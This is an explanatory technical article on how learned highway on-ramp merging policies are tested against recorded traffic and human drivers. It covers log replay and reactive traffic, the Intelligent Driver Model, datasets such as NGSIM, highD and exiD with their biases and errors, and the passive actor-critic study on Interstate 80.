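# Testing learned highway merging policies on recorded traffic and against human drivers

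## How a recorded merge becomes a test

In a highway merge, a vehicle leaves an entry ramp and joins the traffic on a motorway. This is a standard problem in automated driving because the vehicle has to fit between other drivers, at speed, before its own lane ends. Researchers often test merging software on recordings of real traffic. They pick a driver who merged and replace that driver's car in the recording with a simulated car that the software controls. They then report how often the simulated car reached the motorway without a crash, and sometimes how its driving compares with that of people.

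Road tests are slow and expensive, and Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) note in *SimNet* that no two of them ever meet exactly the same situation, which makes it hard to compare one version of a system with the next. A recording can be replayed as often as needed, with the same ramp and the same cars over the same few seconds. But the people in it were responding to a different driver, not to the policy being tested.

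### The merging task

A ramp usually leads into an acceleration lane, which runs beside the motorway's through lanes (the mainline) for some distance and then ends. Some ramps have no such lane, and the driver has to join at a more or less fixed point. In both cases the driver gets close to the speed of mainline traffic, chooses a gap between two successive mainline vehicles, and moves into it. The vehicle at the front of the gap is the leader and the one at the rear is the follower. Engineers call the vehicle under test the ego vehicle, and here it always comes from the ramp.

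The mainline has right of way. Under rule 259 of Britain's Highway Code (*Motorways (253 to 274)*), joining drivers should give priority to traffic already on the motorway and match its speed to fit safely into the left-hand lane. *Learning Highway Ramp Merging Via Reinforcement Learning with Temporally-Extended Actions* (Triest, Villaflor and Dolan, 2020) starts from the same convention on American roads, where the merging vehicle yields and a good merge disturbs the mainline as little as possible.

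That is enough in light traffic, but in dense traffic there may be no gap large enough to enter safely before the acceleration lane ends. People still manage to merge, and Saxena, Bae and colleagues (2019), in *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to the willingness of other drivers to open a gap. A driver on the ramp edges towards the line beside a gap that is slightly too small. If the driver behind the gap slows down, the merging driver goes in. If that driver closes the gap instead, the merging driver drops back and tries the next one.

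Not every following driver gives way, and the same driver may refuse at one moment and yield a second later. Saxena and colleagues simulate this by giving each car its own probability of cooperating. At every 0.2-second step, the car slows with that probability for a vehicle that has entered the edge of its field of view. It always slows for a vehicle directly ahead. Whether a merge succeeds therefore depends on the following driver as well as the policy being tested.

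### Policies and planners

A policy is a rule that determines how the ego vehicle accelerates, brakes and steers, based on observations such as the positions and speeds of its neighbours and the length of lane remaining. In a learned policy, the rule is typically a neural network, and training sets its parameters.

One way to train a merging policy is reinforcement learning. The policy drives through a simulation many thousands of times, a reward function scores every step, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions that led to a higher total score more likely. For example, the reward used by Saxena and colleagues subtracts points for straying from the desired speed and for jerky control, adds one point for every step in the target lane, and includes a term for the approaching end of the road. None of these terms compares the policy's actions with what a human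 driver would have done.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. Its training data are pairs of a recorded situation and the action a person took in it, and the policy is trained to match the person's action in each situation as closely as possible. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes behaviour cloning as ordinary supervised learning.

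A planner instead generates possible futures at each moment, compares them, and acts on the best. One planner that Saxena and colleagues used for comparison computes a six-second trajectory into the target lane and checks it for collisions with the predicted positions of the other cars. If the trajectory passes, the vehicle takes the first step and the planner starts again; if it fails, the vehicle brakes as hard as it can. One version of the planner assumes that the other cars are stationary, and another that they hold their speed. Neither allows for a driver who yields, so in dense traffic the planner may predict that every path is blocked and keep the vehicle where it is. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. The categories overlap, since a planner may take its predictions from a trained network.

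### From the recording to a result

A trajectory recording gives the position of every vehicle in view at short, regular intervals, from which speed and heading can be calculated. The procedure used by Triest and colleagues is typical of the method. They used NGSIM, a public recording of traffic on two busy American motorways that gives each vehicle's position ten times per second.

They first found every vehicle that starts in the merging lane and made each one the ego vehicle of one test. This gave them 402 tests, 127 of which they kept out of training. For each test, they then removed vehicles that never enter the merging lane or the mainline lane next to it, along with any vehicle behind the ego vehicle on the ramp. The second removal matters because a recorded car coming down the ramp would run into an ego vehicle that hesitated.

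When the test starts, the ego vehicle takes over the recorded driver's starting position and speed, and the policy drives it from then on. At each step the simulator moves all the other cars, passes the new situation to the policy and moves the ego vehicle according to the policy's decision. Triest and colleagues end the test when the ego vehicle either collides with another vehicle or reaches a point 50 m past the merge point in the mainline lane. They chose that distance so that a policy that forces its way in and crashes just afterwards would not count as successful.

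A test can end in success, in collision, or in a no-merge, where the ego vehicle hits nothing but never joins the mainline. In a no-merge, it may have stopped at the end of the acceleration lane or run out of time. Studies define these outcomes differently. Saxena and colleagues, whose traffic is entirely simulated rather than recorded, require the ego vehicle to change lanes within 40 seconds and stay in the new lane for at least five seconds. They count a collision, running out of road, leaving the carriageway and running out of time as failures. Triest and colleagues report only how often the ego vehicle collided. In their set-up, a simple controller steers towards the mainline lane as soon as the ego vehicle passes the merge point, so a no-merge is hardly possible.

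These choices determine what a success rate means. Suppose one policy succeeds in 90 of 100 tests and crashes in the other ten, while another succeeds in 90 and stops on the ramp in the other ten. They have the same success rate but are not equally safe. A collision rate alone doesn't show whether a policy can merge, because a policy can lower it by never leaving the ramp.

The outcomes also do not distinguish a comfortable merge from a near miss. For that, researchers often use time-to-collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speed and heading. For two vehicles in one lane, it is the distance between them divided by their closing speed, so a 20 m gap closing at 5 m/s gives four seconds. If the rear vehicle is slower, the two would not collide at their present speeds. Time-to-collision is projected from a single instant and does not account for anything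 either driver might do to avoid a collision.

### Open loop, closed loop and the other cars

The procedure above is a closed-loop test, in which the ego vehicle's actions determine the situations it meets next. If it brakes a little late, it has to deal with being slightly too close a second later.

In an open-loop test, the policy never controls the car. The researcher shows it a recorded situation and measures how far its proposed trajectory is from what the recorded driver did. The usual measure is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the two paths at the same moments. The test is easy to run and needs no simulator, but it can't show whether small errors would build up, because the next situation comes from the recording whatever the policy proposed. There is also often more than one good way to merge. If the policy picks the gap behind the one the person chose,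 its path may end up one or more car lengths from the recorded path, and the ADE will count that distance as error even if the merge was flawless.

A closed-loop test must also specify how the other cars move. In log replay, they move exactly as recorded, whatever the ego vehicle does. The loop is therefore only half closed, because the ego vehicle's actions change only its own position. In reactive traffic, a model drives the other cars and responds to the ego vehicle. nuPlan, a widely used benchmark for planners, offers both modes, and *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) reports results in each.

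There are still decent reasons to replay recorded traffic. Every surrounding car follows a path that a real driver took, and every run is repeatable. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that replays its traffic, lists realism and reproducibility as the advantages and the lack of reactions as the drawback. *DriveMLP* (2026) adds a reason that concerns training. Its reward depends on the ego vehicle's distance from the recorded driver's position at each step, and the recorded driver is a sensible reference only while the surroundings match what that driver faced. If the other cars react, within a few seconds they will be somewhere else, possibly on the recorded path. The same reasoning applies to ADE in a test with reactive traffic, because the policy and the recorded driver face increasingly different situations.

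### The Intelligent Driver Model

The model that most often drives reactive traffic is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for how a driver accelerates behind the vehicle ahead. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, developed it in 2000 to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. In the form they used, a vehicle's acceleration is

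a · [ 1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (d / s)² ]

where d, the gap that the driver would like to have, is

d = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2·√(a·b))

| Symbol | Meaning | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| v | present speed | |
| s | distance to the vehicle ahead, bumper to bumper | |
| Δv | speed at which the driver is catching up with it | |
| v₀ | desired speed on an empty road | 120 km/h |
| δ | how sharply acceleration fades near the desired speed | 4 |
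| a | maximum acceleration | 0.73 m/s² |
| b | comfortable braking | 1.67 m/s² |
| T | time headway kept to the vehicle ahead | 1.6 s |
| s₀ | distance kept when traffic stands still | 2 m |

The 1 in the bracket stands for full acceleration, and two terms are subtracted from it. The speed term, (v / v₀)^δ, is close to zero at low speed and reaches 1 at the desired speed, so a driver with nothing ahead speeds up to v₀ and stays there. The gap term, (d / s)², compares the desired gap d with the actual gap s. It is negligible when the vehicle ahead is far away and grows quickly once s drops below d.

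The desired gap has three parts: a fixed distance for standing traffic, a distance proportional to speed, and a part that depends on how fast the driver is catching up with the vehicle ahead. At 10 m/s behind a vehicle at the same speed, d is 2 + 16 = 18 m. The third part produces the anticipation that gave the model its name. A driver who still has plenty of room before an obstacle brakes gently at first, while one who is already too close brakes harder than necessary until comfortable braking is enough again. Treiber and colleagues show that this keeps the model free of collisions in a single lane.

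A merge involves two lanes, but an IDM driver responds only to the vehicle ahead in its own lane. The follower therefore doesn't make room for the ego vehicle, and the two can't begin to negotiate, until the ego vehicle counts as the one ahead. The formula doesn't specify when a car on the ramp starts to count, so researchers have to add a rule, as Saxena and colleagues did with their probabilities of cooperating.

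*nuPlan-R* (2025) illustrates the problem with a junction where an IDM car always forces its way through, while a car driven by the paper's learned traffic model yields much as people do. The paper also sends an ego vehicle along the recorded human path through both kinds of traffic. On nuPlan's composite score out of 100, which combines safety, progress and comfort, the same human path earns 75.86 among IDM cars and 94.25 among the learned ones. Part of the loss must come from IDM cars no longer being where the real drivers were, since the ego vehicle on its fixed path cannot adjust to them. Still, a test in which human driving loses about a quarter of the points is not well suited to comparing a policy with humans.

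### Two biases of log replay

Replayed traffic causes a different problem. Suppose an ego vehicle 5 m long, travelling at 8 m/s, enters the middle of a 12 m gap, leaving 3.5 m in front of it and 3.5 m behind. The follower is travelling at 10 m/s, so it closes in at 2 m/s. Under log replay, if the recorded driver held that speed, the follower hits the ego vehicle after 1.75 seconds, and the test counts as a collision.

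If the follower instead brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it slows to 8 m/s in one second and comes only 1 m closer, so the gap stops shrinking at 2.5 m. The driver could have waited a full second before braking and still have kept half a metre. The time-to-collision at the moment of entry is 1.75 seconds in both versions. That figure assumes neither car changes speed, and in log replay the follower doesn't brake, so the projected collision happens.

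(An IDM follower would overdo it. With the values in the table its desired gap at that moment is about 27 m against an actual 3.5 m, and the formula returns a deceleration of some 43 m/s², more than four times the acceleration of gravity. Simulators need a cap on braking before the model can take part in a tight merge at all.)

In log replay, a car that departs from what the recorded driver did can be hit from behind, because the following vehicles do not brake in response. Bergamini and colleagues point out that even slight braking by the tested car is enough to make the car behind hit it. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) likewise reports many collisions under replay once the tested car leaves the recorded path. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AETHER* that replay mixes a planner's errors with artefacts of the recording. Triest and colleagues note that none of the methods they tested reached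 a collision rate of zero, and directly afterwards mention that the recorded vehicles do not respond to the tested car.

The opposite bias is harder to see because it produces successes. The 12 m gap might have been only 8 m long four seconds earlier, and grown because the recorded follower saw a car on the ramp and dropped 1 m/s below the leader's speed. With the merging car deleted, the follower still slows down, so a policy that arrives at the recorded moment gets a 12 m gap it did nothing to create. The test doesn't show whether the policy could have created that gap itself.

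The recorded driver's own path is therefore always safe in replay. The other cars did not hit the driver in the recording, and the replayed cars leave the same moving gap. An ego vehicle that retraced the path exactly would merge successfully every time, even if it ignored every other car. The closer a policy keeps to the recorded driver's timing and choice of gap, the better protected it is. If it chooses the next gap back instead, the replayed car behind that gap will not make room, because its driver had no reason to do so in the recording.

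A policy may also learn to use this hint without imitating human drivers. Triest and colleagues give their policy the lengths of three nearby gaps and the rate at which each is growing or shrinking. This information is sensible to use on the road, but in a replayed merge, a gap that grows for no visible reason is quite likely the one the missing driver was about to take. It is unknown whether their policy used this, but Bergamini and colleagues found a planner doing something similar at junctions. The planner was trained on human driving and would not pull away until neighbouring cars began to move. Under log replay it always pulled away, because the neighbouring cars moved as they had in the recording. In traffic that reacted to the planner, it stayed stopped because the cars behind were waiting for it to move first.

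## The recordings and what they leave out

Both biases are strongest in dense traffic. On a nearly empty motorway, nobody had to make room for the merging driver, and replay distorts very little. The conclusions researchers can draw from a merge test therefore depend on which recording they used and how crowded the road was.

### Rooftop cameras and drones

Triest and colleagues took their 402 tests from NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), a recording the United States government collected to help researchers model individual drivers (Federal Highway Administration, *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset*, 2006). Its motorway part covers Interstate 80 (I-80) in Emeryville, near San Francisco, and US Highway 101 (US-101) in Los Angeles. According to *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018), seven cameras filmed I-80 from a building 97 m high, and eight filmed US-101 from one 154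 m high. Each camera filmed its own piece of the road, and software joined the pieces.

Traffic was slow at both sites. The I-80 recording covers three 15-minute periods between 4:00 and 5:30 p.m., according to *Evaluation of the Gradient Boosting of Regression Trees Method* (2018). The speed limit was 105 km/h, but no vehicle at either site averaged more than 75 km/h. The overall average speed, calculated as total distance driven divided by total driving time, was about 29 km/h.

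Krajewski and colleagues made their own recording, highD, with a drone that hovered high beside motorways around Cologne. Drivers hardly notice a drone at that height, and vehicles don't hide one another when seen from above. The average speed in the recording is about 101 km/h.

The same totals give a rough estimate of traffic density. NGSIM has 174 vehicle-hours of driving in 1.5 hours of video, so on average 116 vehicles were in view at once, or one for every 22 to 33 m of lane. In highD the average is 27 vehicles, counting both directions, or one for every 60 to 90 m of lane.

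A later recording, exiD, applies the drone method to motorway entries and exits. The page *exiD (LevelX)*, in the documentation for the driving-simulation library Tactics2D, lists four sites with no speed limit, two with a limit of 100 km/h and one with a limit of 120 km/h.

| | NGSIM (motorways) | highD | exiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | California, 2 sites | around Cologne, 6 sites | Germany, 7 sites |
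| Year | 2005–2006 | 2017–2018 | 2021 |
| Filmed from | tall buildings | drone | drone |
| Positions per second | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Road in view | 500–640 m | about 420 m | about 420 m |
| Length of film | 1.5 hours | 16.5 hours | over 16 hours |
| Vehicles | 9,206 | about 110,000 | 69,172 |
| Merges taken from it | 402 and 637 in two studies | 75 | 3,943 at four sites |

The figures in the last row depend on how each study filtered its data as well as on the traffic. The 637 merges come from an experiment on I-80 with passive actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method covered in the next section. The 3,943 come from an analysis of human merging by Yang Li, Yang Liu and colleagues (2023), *A reproducible approach to merging behavior analysis based on High Definition Map*.

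Traffic in exiD was fairly light. Even for merges with a mainline vehicle both ahead and behind, Yang Li and colleagues measured an average flow of 557 vehicles per hour, or about one every six and a half seconds, in the nearest mainline lane just upstream.

Honda's HOMER (Highway On-ramp MERging) dataset covers American ramps. Holley, D'sa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations*, surveyed more than 50,000 ramps and picked eight because they wanted a wide range of speeds, slopes, lane counts and acceleration-lane lengths: five in Virginia, two in Michigan and one in Ohio. They used two roadside lidars, which measure distance with laser light, instead of cameras, and processed about 26.7 hours of data.

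INTERACTION is broader and includes roundabouts and intersections. According to *Scene-Extrapolation* (2024), it covers eleven locations in three countries, records ten positions per second and is divided into four-second cases. Its highway ramp is congested, and *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (2020) uses the dataset because negotiations and near-collisions are common in it. *Unraveling Spatial-Temporal Patterns and Heterogeneity of Merging Behavior* (2024) notes that INTERACTION contains no heavy vehicles and that AD4CHE, a 2023 recording of congested Chinese motorways, has no vans. AD4CHE is relevant here mainly as the training data for a traffic model described later.

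There are also smaller recordings of motorway entrances and exits. The *dora dataset*, from the Austrian university JKU, has 2,521 vehicles on more than 600 m of Austrian road and 2,783 on more than 200 m of Italian road.

### The ramp in highD

Sources disagree about whether highD contains any merges. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-scenario highway lane-change intention prediction*, describe it as six straight segments without ramps. Yet Xiao Li, Kaiwen Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario*, tested a planner on 75 merging vehicles from highD: 18 in recording 58, 21 in recording 59 and 36 in recording 60.

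In *V2V Spatiotemporal Interactive Pattern Recognition and Risk Analysis in Lane Changes*, Zhang, Zou and Wu (2021) went through the highD sites for a study of ordinary lane changes and found that three of the 60 recordings show a merge segment. They left that site out because three recordings were too few for their purpose. So highD does have a ramp, and the description by Shi and colleagues fits only the other 57 recordings.

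The 75 merges are a narrow sample. All three recordings come from the same location on one Wednesday morning in July 2018, between 9.15 and 9.53, so even a planner that handles every merge has been tested on only one road layout and about half an hour of traffic.

### From a misplaced car to a false collision

Speed is the change in position between two frames divided by the time between them, and acceleration is the change in speed divided by the same time. Because that time is short, each division magnifies small errors.

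Suppose a car drives at a steady 10 m/s while a camera system records it ten times per second. Its true positions in five successive frames are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 m. If the software places it 0.3 m too far forward in the third frame, the recorded positions are 0, 1, 2.3, 3 and 4 m. The speeds calculated from them are 10, 13, 7 and 10 m/s, and the accelerations are +30, −60 and +30 m/s². The car appears to brake at about six times the acceleration of gravity. In general, an error e in a single frame produces a false speed of e/Δt and a false acceleration of up to 2e/Δt², where Δt is the time between frames.

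A 3 m/s error in closing speed, as here, also makes time-to-collision inaccurate. For the 20 m gap used earlier, the result would be either 2.5 or 10 seconds instead of four.

Position errors can also make two cars overlap in the recording. If two cars stand 2 m apart in a queue, and the software puts the front one 1 m too far back and the rear one 1.2 m too far forward, they overlap by 20 cm. Krajewski and colleagues report that NGSIM also sometimes assigns two cars driving side by side to the same lane, so that overtaking looks like a collision. In log replay, an ego vehicle could hit a car that was not where the recording puts it, or merge safely into a space that did not exist.

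The usual remedy is smoothing, which replaces each position with a weighted average of the positions around it. Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, proposed a smoothing method for NGSIM because earlier studies had mostly used the raw positions. A plain average over eleven frames would reduce the 0.3 m error above to less than 3 cm, and the largest false acceleration from 60 to about 2.7 m/s². It would also make a real emergency stop look more gradual, and it would do little to reduce an error that lasts several seconds.

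NGSIM has many persistent errors. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) plots the recorded positions onto the I-80 video and shows that they drift away from the vehicles, with large errors for tall vehicles such as buses. The paper also finds errors at almost every shockwave, the wave of braking that travels backwards through a queue. Krajewski and colleagues trace further errors to the places where images from neighbouring cameras join.

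Coifman and Li (2017) note in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* that the recording had become the de facto standard in its field, while a growing minority of researchers found unrealistic relationships in it. By then, Montanino and Punzo had released a smoothed version of part of the data. According to Krajewski and colleagues, Coifman and Li concluded that filtering could not fix many of the tracking errors and that someone would have to extract the vehicles from the video again.

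Coifman's group did this by hand in a later paper and found scale errors in the original conversion from image coordinates to road coordinates. The new data follow 23% more vehicles over a 14% longer distance. For a merge test, a missing vehicle may be worse than a misplaced one. If any of the missing vehicles were in the lane next to the ramp, a policy tested on the original data would be given an empty space where the real driver saw a car.

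The drone recordings are much cleaner. In highD, the average position error is below 3 cm in each direction, measured against hand-drawn outlines. But at 25 frames per second, positions are only 0.04 seconds apart, so a 3 cm error in a single frame would still produce a false acceleration of 37.5 m/s². Krajewski and colleagues therefore smooth their data as well. Any study that compares a policy's comfort or braking with that of recorded drivers is using smoothed trajectories for those drivers.

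### Where people merge, and into what gaps

The best account of human merging in these recordings is the exiD analysis by Yang Li and colleagues. They used four of the seven sites, leaving out one with two merges in a row, one where entering and leaving traffic cross paths, and one where the end of the acceleration lane is out of frame.

On a German acceleration lane, a solid line separates the first stretch from the mainline, and drivers may cross only once the line becomes dashed. Yang Li and colleagues measured how far each vehicle travelled beyond that point before its centre crossed the line. Because the permitted stretch ranged from 160 to 220 m, they divided this distance by the stretch's length, so that 0% means an immediate merge and 100% a merge at the very end. They grouped the merges by the vehicles within 100 m in the nearest mainline lane.

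The published averages give cars, vans and trucks equal weight, although over 90% of the merging vehicles were cars. The positions and times below are for cars only, with each site weighted by its number of cars.

| Mainline vehicles within 100 m | Share of merges | Position of merge | Time before crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 31% | 2.5 s |
| Leader only | 35% | 27% | 2.1 s |
| Follower only | 13% | 43% | 3.3 s |
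| Leader and follower | 30% | 37% | 2.9 s |
| Leader that had just overtaken, no follower | 2% | 56% | 5.1 s |
| Leader that had just overtaken, and a follower | 2% | 60% | 5.5 s |

Most drivers merge early. The average car crossed the line about a third of the way along the merging lane, after two or three seconds. About two thirds of all merges went into a space that was open at the front, the back or both, meaning that there was no car within 100 m on that side. If the limit is extended to 200 m, the share of merges with both a leader and a follower rises to 53%, but a merging driver has little need to negotiate with a follower 150 m back. A policy could therefore do well on a random sample of exiD merges without being able to negotiate with nearby traffic, which is what makes merging hard.

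The last two rows show the hard cases, in which a mainline vehicle that had been behind the merging driver went past first. These cases make up less than 5% of the total. Merging drivers waited about twice as long in them and used more than half of the lane. Yang Li and colleagues also found the lowest times-to-collision in these cases. For cars without a follower, the average was below two seconds at three sites and below three seconds at the fourth.

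The low time-to-collision values come partly from the formula, which they also applied to vehicles in different lanes. A car overtaking in the next lane can therefore get a low value without being on course to hit anyone. Still, a test that failed every merge with a time-to-collision under two seconds would fail many human drivers.

*Evaluation of Connected Vehicle Identification-Aware Mixed Traffic Freeway Cooperative Merging* (2024) also finds merges at the start, middle and end of the lane in exiD, and attributes them to aggressive, moderate and conservative drivers respectively. The table suggests that driving style is at most half of the explanation. People merge later when there is someone behind them, so the same driver could count as aggressive on an empty road and conservative on a busy one.

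*Unraveling Spatial-Temporal Patterns and Heterogeneity of Merging Behavior* reports average speeds of 23.4 m/s (84 km/h) for merging vehicles and 30.0 m/s (108 km/h) for mainline vehicles that change lanes. This difference of 24 km/h is usually larger than the one a merging driver faces at the gap, because mainline drivers who change lanes are often overtaking, while the lane next to the ramp carries many of the trucks, which in highD typically drive at about 80 km/h. Shi and colleagues compared the speeds of vehicles and their neighbours at the moment of a lane change, and most of the differences in exiD were close to zero. Their sample includes every kind of lane change, but the result fits the rule that a joining driver should match the speed of the traffic.

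### Completed merges on a short stretch of road

Yang Li and colleagues' software identifies a merge by finding the frame in which a vehicle from the ramp crosses into the mainline. It therefore misses drivers who crashed before crossing, as well as those still waiting at the end of the lane when the recording ended. The human success rate in a set of merges chosen this way is 100% by construction. Triest and colleagues avoided this filter by including every vehicle that started in the merging lane.

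Even a complete set would contain too few merges to show how often people crash. If 3,943 merges passed without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as about one in 1,300 merges, at 95% confidence. Close calls are easier to find. Krajewski and colleagues detected critical situations in highD, mainly from tailgating and risky lane changes.

The analysis also leaves out drivers who crossed the solid line before merging was legal, so it misses some of the boldest merges. By Yang Li and colleagues' counts, these drivers made up about 7% of merging vehicles at one site and 5% at another. *Unraveling Spatial-Temporal Patterns and Heterogeneity of Merging Behavior* puts the share at more than 30% for the same two sites but gives no counts. Bad weather is also missing, at least from highD, because the drone flew only on sunny, windless days between 8 am and 5 pm.

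The length of the filmed road also limits what the recordings show. In highD, vehicles stay in view for a median of 13.6 seconds, and only 5,600 of more than 11,000 lane changes are recorded from start to finish. Some drivers in exiD spent more than five seconds beside the mainline before moving over, and the four-second cases in INTERACTION are too short to show such a merge in full. At one exiD site, the film misses the end of the acceleration lane, where a driver who had found no gap would have run out of road.

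The recordings often leave out the start of the approach too. A driver coming down a ramp can look across at the mainline and begin to match a gap before entering the camera's view. The ego vehicle starts at that driver's position and speed, so it benefits from this preparation. A policy that starts 30 m behind a good gap at the right speed has an easier task than one that has to plan the whole approach.

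Mainline drivers also prepare early. Holley and colleagues counted how often followers changed lanes when a vehicle was merging in front of them, including only followers who had been within 60 m of the merging vehicle for more than five seconds. Of these, 80 out of 3,411 changed lanes in HOMER (2.3%) and 55 out of 702 in exiD (7.8%). But a driver who sees a busy ramp from far away and moves over at once never becomes a follower, so neither count includes them. In replay, the policy under test benefits from the room these drivers made in the lane next to the ramp before they appeared in the recording.

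## Passive actor-critic on Interstate 80: 92% success and the human-chosen gap

Nishi, Doshi and Prokhorov (2017) made an early claim that a learned policy merges about as well as people. In *Freeway Merging in Congested Traffic based on Multipolicy Decision Making*, they tested their policy on 637 recorded merges in congested traffic on I-80 and reported a success rate of 92%, which they called "comparable to human decision making". Researchers still cite the longer 2019 journal version, for example in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025).

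The 2017 paper was a workshop talk, according to *Contributed Talks* (2017), the programme page of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The paper is brief and doesn't define success or specify whether the test merges were also used for training. Shortly before, a group including some of the same researchers had described a nearly identical experiment in a method paper, *Actor-Critic for Linearly-Solvable Continuous MDP with Partially Known Dynamics* (Nishi, James and colleagues, 2017). That paper gives both details, at least for its own version of the test.

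### Learning from recorded merges

Reinforcement learning usually requires a policy to try actions and observe the results. On a public road, this would include manoeuvres that end in a crash or a near miss. A simulator removes the danger but requires a model of how drivers behave in congested traffic, which is very difficult to build. Passive actor-critic, the method in both papers, instead learns from recordings of people merging.

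It splits the change from one moment to the next into parts:

next state = state + A(state)·Δt + B·u·Δt + noise

Here u is the ego vehicle's acceleration and Δt is the time step. The B term is the effect of that acceleration on the ego vehicle's own motion, which follows from basic mechanics. The A term, the passive dynamics, covers everything that would happen if the ego vehicle held its speed, including what the other drivers do. A doesn't need an explicit formula because the recording contains many examples of it.

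But the recorded drivers accelerated and braked, so the researchers first have to remove the effect of those actions. Suppose a driver on the ramp is 1 m/s slower than the leader and accelerates at 1 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the difference is 0.9 m/s. Removing the 0.1 m/s the driver gained by accelerating brings the difference back to 1 m/s, as if the driver had kept a constant speed. The effects of what the leader and follower did in that tenth of a second stay in the data.

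For a single step this is reasonable, since hardly anyone reacts within a tenth of a second. Over several seconds, the follower does respond to the merging driver, and the data include some of that response. If followers tended to slow down when a car was beside the middle of the gap, the gap will grow in those training examples. The policy can therefore learn to expect followers to make room for it, although replayed cars can't react to what it does.

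### A Bellman equation without a choice of action

The method gives each state x a value V(x), the cost that the ego vehicle should expect from there on if it drives as well as possible, measured relative to the long-run average V_avg. Values of this kind satisfy a Bellman equation, which ties the value of one state to the values of the states that may follow:

V_avg + V(x) = min over u of [ q(x)·Δt + control cost of u + E V(next) ]

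The state cost q measures how bad it is to be in state x, and E is the expected value. The minimum is hard to find because it depends on where every possible acceleration would lead, and the recording shows only what one driver did.

In 2006 Emanuel Todorov introduced a class of problems in which the minimization over actions disappears. It disappears because the penalty for an action depends on how much the action changes the probabilities of the next states, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. For the merging car, the penalty is u²·Δt / (2S), where S is larger when traffic is noisier. Hard acceleration therefore carries a much larger penalty than gentle acceleration.

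With this charge, the lowest achievable sum of control cost and expected future cost is −ln E[e^(−V(next))], where the expectation assumes that the ego vehicle holds its speed. Writing Z = e^(−V) and Z_avg = e^(−V_avg) turns the Bellman equation into

Z_avg · Z(x) = e^(−q(x)·Δt) · E[Z(next)]

This version is linear in Z and contains no actions at all. The samples it needs are the corrected steps described above.

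A small example shows how averaging Z accounts for the choice of action. Suppose that holding speed leads with equal probability to a state with V = 1 or one with V = 3, so the average V is 2. The corresponding Z values are 0.37 and 0.05, and their average, 0.21, corresponds to V = 1.57. The ego vehicle can achieve this reduction of 0.43 by accelerating to make the better state more likely, and the figure already includes the penalty for acceleration.

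Training has two parts. The critic is a neural network that estimates Z. It takes a recorded step, compares the two sides of the equation and adjusts its parameters to bring them closer together. The actor converts the result into an acceleration:

u = −S · Bᵀ · ∂V/∂x

So the car accelerates if more speed would lower the expected cost and brakes if more speed would raise it. The actor's only task is to estimate S, because nobody knows the noise level of real traffic in advance. In the method paper, Nishi and colleagues compare passive actor-critic with Z-learning, an older method that calculates S from a separate estimate of the noise. Passive actor-critic succeeded in 93% of the I-80 merges, significantly more than Z-learning. Both methods did poorly when a simpler function approximator replaced the neural network.

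### Four variables and a cost

The state has only four variables: the positions and speeds of the follower and the ego vehicle, all relative to the leader. It does not include the length of ramp remaining, so the policy acts the same way with 200 m left as with 20 m, whereas a person running out of road will accept a worse gap or brake. The policy also controls only acceleration, so it never decides when to cross into the mainline.

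The cost is lowest when the ego vehicle is in the middle of the gap and moving at the follower's speed. Let d be the ego vehicle's distance behind the leader, L the follower's distance behind the leader, and w the difference in speed between the ego vehicle and the follower. Then

q = k₁ · [ 1 − exp( −k₂·(1 − 2d/L)² − k₃·w² ) ]

Inside the gap, k₁ is 1 and both k₂ and k₃ are 10. Outside it, k₁ is 10, k₂ is 10 and k₃ is 0.

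The workshop paper's version of this formula has two errors. The numerator and denominator contain the same distance, so the fraction always equals 2 and the ego vehicle's position drops out. The formula also uses the speed difference between leader and follower, which the ego vehicle's acceleration does not directly change. As printed, it would give a cost of almost exactly 1 everywhere inside the gap, so it would not steer the policy toward the middle. The method paper prints the version above but numbers the cars differently. A related Toyota patent granted in 2018, *Control policy learning and vehicle control method based on reinforcement learning*, gives the same weights and describes the same aim in words.

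For a follower 20 m behind the leader, and with speeds in metres per second as in the method paper's simulation, the formula gives these costs:

| Position of the ego vehicle | Same speed as follower | 0.2 m/s difference | 1 m/s difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the gap | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 2 m from the middle | 0.33 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 5 m from the middle | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Outside the gap | 10 | 10 | 10 |

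The cost changes most between the inside and the outside of the gap. Inside the gap it levels off quickly, and at a speed difference of 1 m/s it is the same in the middle as at the edge.

The formula also treats every car as a point and has no separate penalty for collisions. If all three cars are 4.5 m long and the ego vehicle is 6 m from the middle, it overlaps one of its neighbours lengthwise by half a metre. The cost is 0.97 whether the ego vehicle is still on the ramp, where the overlap is harmless, or in the mainline lane, where it would be a collision.

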